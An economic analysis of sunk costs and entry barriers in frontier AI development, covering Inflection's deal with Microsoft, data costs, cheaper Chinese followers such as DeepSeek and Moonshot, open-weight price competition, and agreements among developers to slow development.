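The American startup Inflection AI made a chatbot called Pi and trained its own large models. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion in a round co-led by Microsoft, which brought its total funding to about $1.5 billion. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its roughly 70 employees. Inflection stayed in business but turned to selling AI services to companies.

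According to press reports, Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, of which $620 million was for a non-exclusive license to its technology and the rest was for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring. Neither company published a full account of the terms, so these sums are less certain than those in the SpaceX and Anthropic filings.

Reports at the time said Inflection's early investors were due 1.5 times their stake and later ones 1.1 times. Those multiples are well above the 50% recovery implied by dividing Microsoft's $650 million payment by $1.3 billion of investment. If everyone got them, the payouts would total nearly $1.8 billion, about $1.1 billion more than Microsoft paid. Either Inflection still had most of the money it had raised, or the multiples applied only to some investors. In the first case, investors did well largely because the company stopped before spending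 their money. Unspent cash isn't part of K, and recovering it doesn't show what a team or a model is worth.

The $650 million doesn't show what the model would have sold for on its own either. Microsoft got the license along with the people who knew how to use and improve the technology, and it might have paid far less for the weights alone. Microsoft was also an investor in Inflection, so it had reasons to treat the other shareholders well that an outside buyer would not have had.

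In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that hiring the team, together with the license, counted as a merger it could review, even though Microsoft had not bought the company. It cleared the deal without an in-depth investigation because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to reduce competition substantially. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had only a tiny share of British chatbot use. The decision leaves entrants able to exit through similar deals, but a deal involving a more successful company might not be cleared. Regulators are most likely to object when the buyer is a strong incumbent, which is also the buyer likely to pay the most.

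A competitor can normally hire a company's researchers without paying the company anything. California, where many AI developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a rival. Salaries already paid are therefore sunk for the company, although the researchers keep their skills and lose little if the company fails. Those skills can be extremely valuable. In 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years.

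Employers try to make leaving expensive. According to Rijo, Anthropic's filing includes a class of voting stock that employees lose if they join a competitor. If the stock is valuable to them, an entrant has to offer more to hire them, which raises its cost of entry without giving it an asset it could resell.

### Data

The antitrust writers Alden Abbott and Satya Marar argue that data need not keep newcomers out of AI, because a developer without its own data can buy it. This is a fair answer to the claim that only companies with billions of users can train a good model. But their argument only covers buying data, and contestability also depends on whether the entrant can resell it.

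A developer usually can't recover what it spends on licensed data. A license to train on a newspaper's archive, for example, typically doesn't let the developer pass the archive on. Even if it did, the used license would be worth little, because data owners can sell the same data many times and the next developer could easily buy it from the newspaper.

Anthropic's spending on printed books is an extreme example of a cost that is hard to recover. In a June 2025 ruling, Judge William Alsup described how the company bought millions of books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. He held that this was lawful, partly because each scan replaced a copy Anthropic had paid for and the company did not distribute the scans. Anthropic could have resold the printed books if it had not destroyed them, and selling the scans would have undermined the reasoning that supported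 their legality.

Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate sites, and Alsup did not excuse that. The company settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. In return, the authors dropped their claims over past copying. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, and it got no license for future training and nothing it could sell. An entrant that buys its books can avoid such a settlement, although most of what it pays for them will also be sunk.

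Data that a company produces itself may keep its value better. SpaceX describes the roughly 350 million daily posts on X as an advantage for Grok. If SpaceX stopped developing models, it could still license those posts to other developers. But X had collected posts for years before xAI existed, and a newcomer without such a business has to pay for data that it probably can't resell.

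## Cheaper followers: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot

A developer that quits loses most of what it spent on staff, experiments and data, so a newcomer's risk depends on how much it must spend on them. Since late 2024, several Chinese companies have released models that perform close to the American leaders' on far smaller budgets. If a follower can enter for a small fraction of the leaders' cost, it would lose little even if it recovered none of its spending.

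### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model and reported that training took about 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months older. A month later, many commentators were comparing the $5.6 million with the billions that American developers were spending, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

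The number of hours is plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in all. To do that in the given number of hours, the chips would have had to run at 33 percent of their peak speed, which is near the top of the usual range for H800s.

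The comparison with American budgets was wrong, though. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also left out salaries and the price of the chips. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s. At $30,000 per chip, doubled to cover servers and networking, the cluster would cost about $120 million. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent more than $500 million on chips. High-Flyer had bought many of them for its trading research before it founded DeepSeek and could have returned them to that use, so much of this money was not sunk in AI development.

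### What MiniMax and Z.ai spent

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, provided better figures because they had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute and Z.ai $216 million, over roughly a year ending in mid-2025 or autumn 2025. OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024, 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. But even MiniMax spent 25 times DeepSeek's widely cited $5.6 million.

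Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's R&D compute spending and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6 percent of OpenAI's. That comes to about $32 million for MiniMax and $27 million for Z.ai, for all the models each released in a year. Their K was small by OpenAI's standards, but nearly all of it was sunk, because MiniMax rented all of its R&D compute and Z.ai rented most of its own, so neither would have had many chips to sell if it had quit.

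A follower should need fewer experiments than a leader. Suppose ten methods look promising, each costs $50 million to test, and only one works. A leader that tests all ten spends $500 million, plus $100 million on the final run. A follower that learns which method worked can skip the other nine, so it spends $150 million in total. The final run is 67 percent of the follower's budget and 17 percent of the leader's.

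MiniMax's higher share fits this prediction. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, which would have saved it some work. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and much of MiniMax's result depends on its Hailuo video models. Without them, its share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That figure is probably too low, because Denain and Wu did not remove Hailuo's experiments from the total. With only three companies and such wide margins of error, we can't tell whether followers save much on experiments. Even a low share wouldn't prove that copying saved nothing, since a follower may spend the savings on its own experiments.

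### Why catching up gets cheaper

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about six each year. The paper puts models and tests on a single scale by giving each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and it assumes that a model scores 50 percent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. It fits these values to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test.

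A disputed informal analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 found a much faster fall, of 16- to 60-fold a year. It tracked the least compute that any model had used to reach each of a series of scores. The yearly fall for individual scores ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold, and critics took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. They also suspected that a few developers had used far more compute than they needed, which would make later models look more efficient than they were. Excluding the two main suspects changed the range to 16- to 44-fold. The analyst guessed that the fall in the following year would be 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

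A sixfold yearly fall in the cost of matching a given model is enough to explain DeepSeek-V3's low cost. GPT-4's final training run cost about $80 million at rental prices, and V3's cost a fourteenth of that 21 months later. At the sixfold rate, matching GPT-4 should by then have cost about one twenty-third as much. V3 cost more than that, but it was also a better model.

Developers catch up partly by using methods that others have published, such as the design of DeepSeek's V3. They can also train on a leading model's answers (distillation), which is cheap. If each of the 13 million answers that MiniMax allegedly collected was 2,000 tokens long, buying them at $20 per million tokens would have cost about $520,000. But a leader can try to detect and block customers who do this, and a follower can only copy a model that somebody else has paid to develop.

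If a model's final training run cost $160 million, the earlier estimate for 10^26 FLOP, and the cost of matching it fell sixfold a year, a follower could match it for about $65 million after six months and $27 million after a year. If the cost fell 16-fold a year, it would be $10 million after a year. These figures exclude experiments and staff, and the savings don't apply to an entrant that wants to match the best model on the day it comes out.

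Staying a fixed distance behind the leaders gets more expensive if they keep spending more. Suppose their final runs cost $100 million this year and 3.5 times as much each year after that. Next year a follower can match this year's model for about $17 million, while the leaders spend $350 million. The year after, staying one year behind costs the follower $58 million. That is still only a twenty-first of what the leaders spend that year, but it is 3.5 times what the follower spent the year before. Followers therefore also face the endogenous sunk costs that Sutton described, though smaller ones.

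### Moonshot's Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that its 2.8 trillion parameters made it the world's largest open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) reports that it came within three points of Anthropic's Fable 5 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and cost users about a fifth as much. *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (Liu, 2026) describes fears among some people in Silicon Valley that China was now only weeks behind.

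An improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in October. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3 and half as much as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. It ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Moonshot achieved this by training K3 further rather than building a new model from scratch, and the model's score on a test of command-line work rose from 13 to 67 percent.

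The gap is wider in some fields. In Moonshot's own comparison on a test of scientific computing, K3.1 Pro scored 38 percent, Opus 5.5 scored 63 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 68 percent. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind the closed ones in hacking ability, but it came out a week before K3.1 Pro, which did very well on such tests. Moonshot doesn't match the leaders in every field, but it has come close in much commercial work, where an entrant finds its customers.

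Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of releasing K3 because it was short of computing power (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Unlike Baumol's hit-and-run entrant, a company that has to turn customers away puts little pressure on the incumbent, however good its model is.

The shortage may get worse. Chinese developers could use American chips without importing them by renting data centers in other countries, and The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to K3's development. A US rule issued in November 2026 restricts this. It requires suppliers to get an export license before sending American chips to a foreign data center that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s, as KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) explains.

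At the speeds assumed above, 750 H100s could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in about five months. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 80 million chip-hours, which would take them 12 years. Chinese developers also have chips at home, so the rule won't stop them altogether. But KIberblick, citing unnamed insiders, reports that if Moonshot loses all its foreign computing power, the time between its main releases could grow from six months to a year or more. Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027 at the earliest.

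Free entry, as Baumol defined it, requires that a newcomer can use the same production methods as the incumbent. Moonshot can't, for a legal reason that a higher salvage value wouldn't remove. An American or European entrant wouldn't face the same limit, so K3 may be better evidence of what a follower can do than the trouble with K4 is.

### Is this hit-and-run entry?

The followers have sold much less than their test scores might suggest. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Their annualized revenue is about $11 billion, compared with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, accounts for $4 billion of the $11 billion, and Moonshot and DeepSeek for about $1 billion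 each.

Low revenue makes it hard to recover even a modest training cost. Suppose an entrant spends $160 million on a final run, sells the model's output at an average of $2 per million tokens and keeps $1 of that after paying to run the model. It has to sell 160 trillion tokens to recover the cost of the run, which takes more than five months at a trillion tokens a day. If the final run was 22.6 percent of its spending on R&D compute, as at MiniMax, the total was $708 million and takes almost two years to recover.

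The entrant can keep its $1 profit only until a rival cuts its price or releases something better. If competition pushes the price down to $1.25, the profit shrinks to 25 cents and the entrant has to sell 640 trillion tokens to recover the cost of the final run alone. At a price of $1, it recovers nothing. At full price, the entrant could recover the cost of the final run within six months, the usual gap between Moonshot's main releases, but that would be far too short to recover the rest of the R&D.

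An open-weight developer can lose its customers much faster, because anyone with suitable chips can sell the same model. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, by 张, summarizes a case from Epoch's research. On August 26, 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and began selling it at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose which company runs a model for them. A day later 12 competitors were offering it, and by September 15 there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Over those 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's use fell from 88 to 22 percent, although total use grew by 17 percent.

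In this case T was a matter of days, because Z.ai itself published the weights. Moonshot has tried to keep some of the income from K3 through its license, which requires any company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. It has reportedly sought up to 30 percent of what Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's cloud services earn from K3. If this works, weights could have some salvage value, since a developer could stop training models and still collect fees on the last one. But it is unclear whether copyright protects weights, and fees on a model will disappear as better ones replace it.

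The followers also aren't behaving like companies that plan to take a quick profit and leave. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that MiniMax and Z.ai spent two to three times what they earned, and that neither expected to make a profit in the foreseeable future. They depend on investors who are betting on later returns. Following the leaders was cheap in 2024, but now it takes companies that can raise billions. 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) reports estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group that Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, up from about 9 billion yuan in all of 2025.

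New companies keep entering anyway. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big Chinese technology companies from other lines of business that have started building models from scratch. If they can't sell their models, such companies can still use the models, chips and staff in their main business, so they may lose less than a startup would if they quit. That makes them the most credible potential entrants, although they too would enter intending to stay.

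### Will competition push prices down to running costs?

Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that competition will eventually push the price of using a model toward its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more token. They rely on the Bertrand paradox, economists' name for the kind of price war between identical sellers that kept Stiglitz's entrant out of the market. They think the market for models comes unusually close to these conditions because the leading models perform alike, customers can switch easily, and any developer can serve the whole market over a network.

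Good evidence supports the premise that the models are similar. In Ho and colleagues' data from late 2025, the ten best models were within 0.2 units of one another on a scale where the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, so less than five months of progress separated them. The sellers of GLM 5.3 Flash were even closer to the textbook case because they sold the same weights.

But a price equal to marginal cost leaves nothing to pay for research. If frontier developers expected prices to fall that far, fewer would pay for the next model, and those that did could charge more. Narayanan and Kapur accept that developers are currently on an "upgrade treadmill," reinvesting their revenue in ever more expensive training, but they expect prices to approach marginal cost once the treadmill slows.

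While the frontier keeps moving, repeated R&D spending protects the leaders. A follower can match last year's model cheaply, but by then many customers want this year's. OpenAI and Anthropic have about ten times the revenue of six competitors that mostly charge far less, which suggests that many customers will pay a lot for a somewhat better model. But the revenue gap overstates this advantage. Moonshot was turning customers away because it lacked chips, and much of the money spent on open-weight models goes to other companies that run them. 张 reports that only about 8 percent of customers' spending on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek itself.

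Profit margins alone can't show which view is right. Rhodium estimated that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, was about 65 percent in July 2026, so its prices were well above marginal cost. But contestability theory predicts prices that cover all costs, including research. Anthropic made an operating loss over the quarter that included July, so a 65 percent margin doesn't prove it was overcharging. DeepSeek's margin of about 45 percent doesn't suggest a price war that pushed prices down to marginal cost, either. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that leading Chinese developers were raising prices and adding commercial licenses to get a better return on their investments.

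SemiAnalysis has argued that a shortage of computing power will keep the leaders' margins high, while Narayanan and Kapur expect more data centers and better methods to end the shortage. They think developers will then protect their profits by selling products that customers find hard to leave, such as AI agents that store a company's documents and learn its procedures. That would create a different barrier to entry, because a newcomer with an equally good and cheaper model would still have to persuade customers to move years of accumulated work.

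The marginal-cost view already looks mostly right for capabilities that are about a year old, because many companies can match them and open weights let others sell them. At the frontier, the need to keep paying for R&D still protects the leaders. How much it protects them depends on how much customers will pay to be six months ahead, and the protection would shrink quickly if older models became good enough for most work.

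### Agreements to slow development

Low entry costs would weaken an agreement among a few leading developers to slow down. If the leaders stopped training stronger models, a follower six months behind might catch up in about that time, and the leaders would have to let it pass them or abandon the agreement. Followers would probably slow down too, because they would have no newer model to copy and would have to pay for failed experiments themselves, so the agreement could hold longer than DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure suggests. But several companies are now within months of the leaders and can raise billions of dollars, so a lasting agreement would probably have to include them or restrict the large computing clusters they would need to go further.
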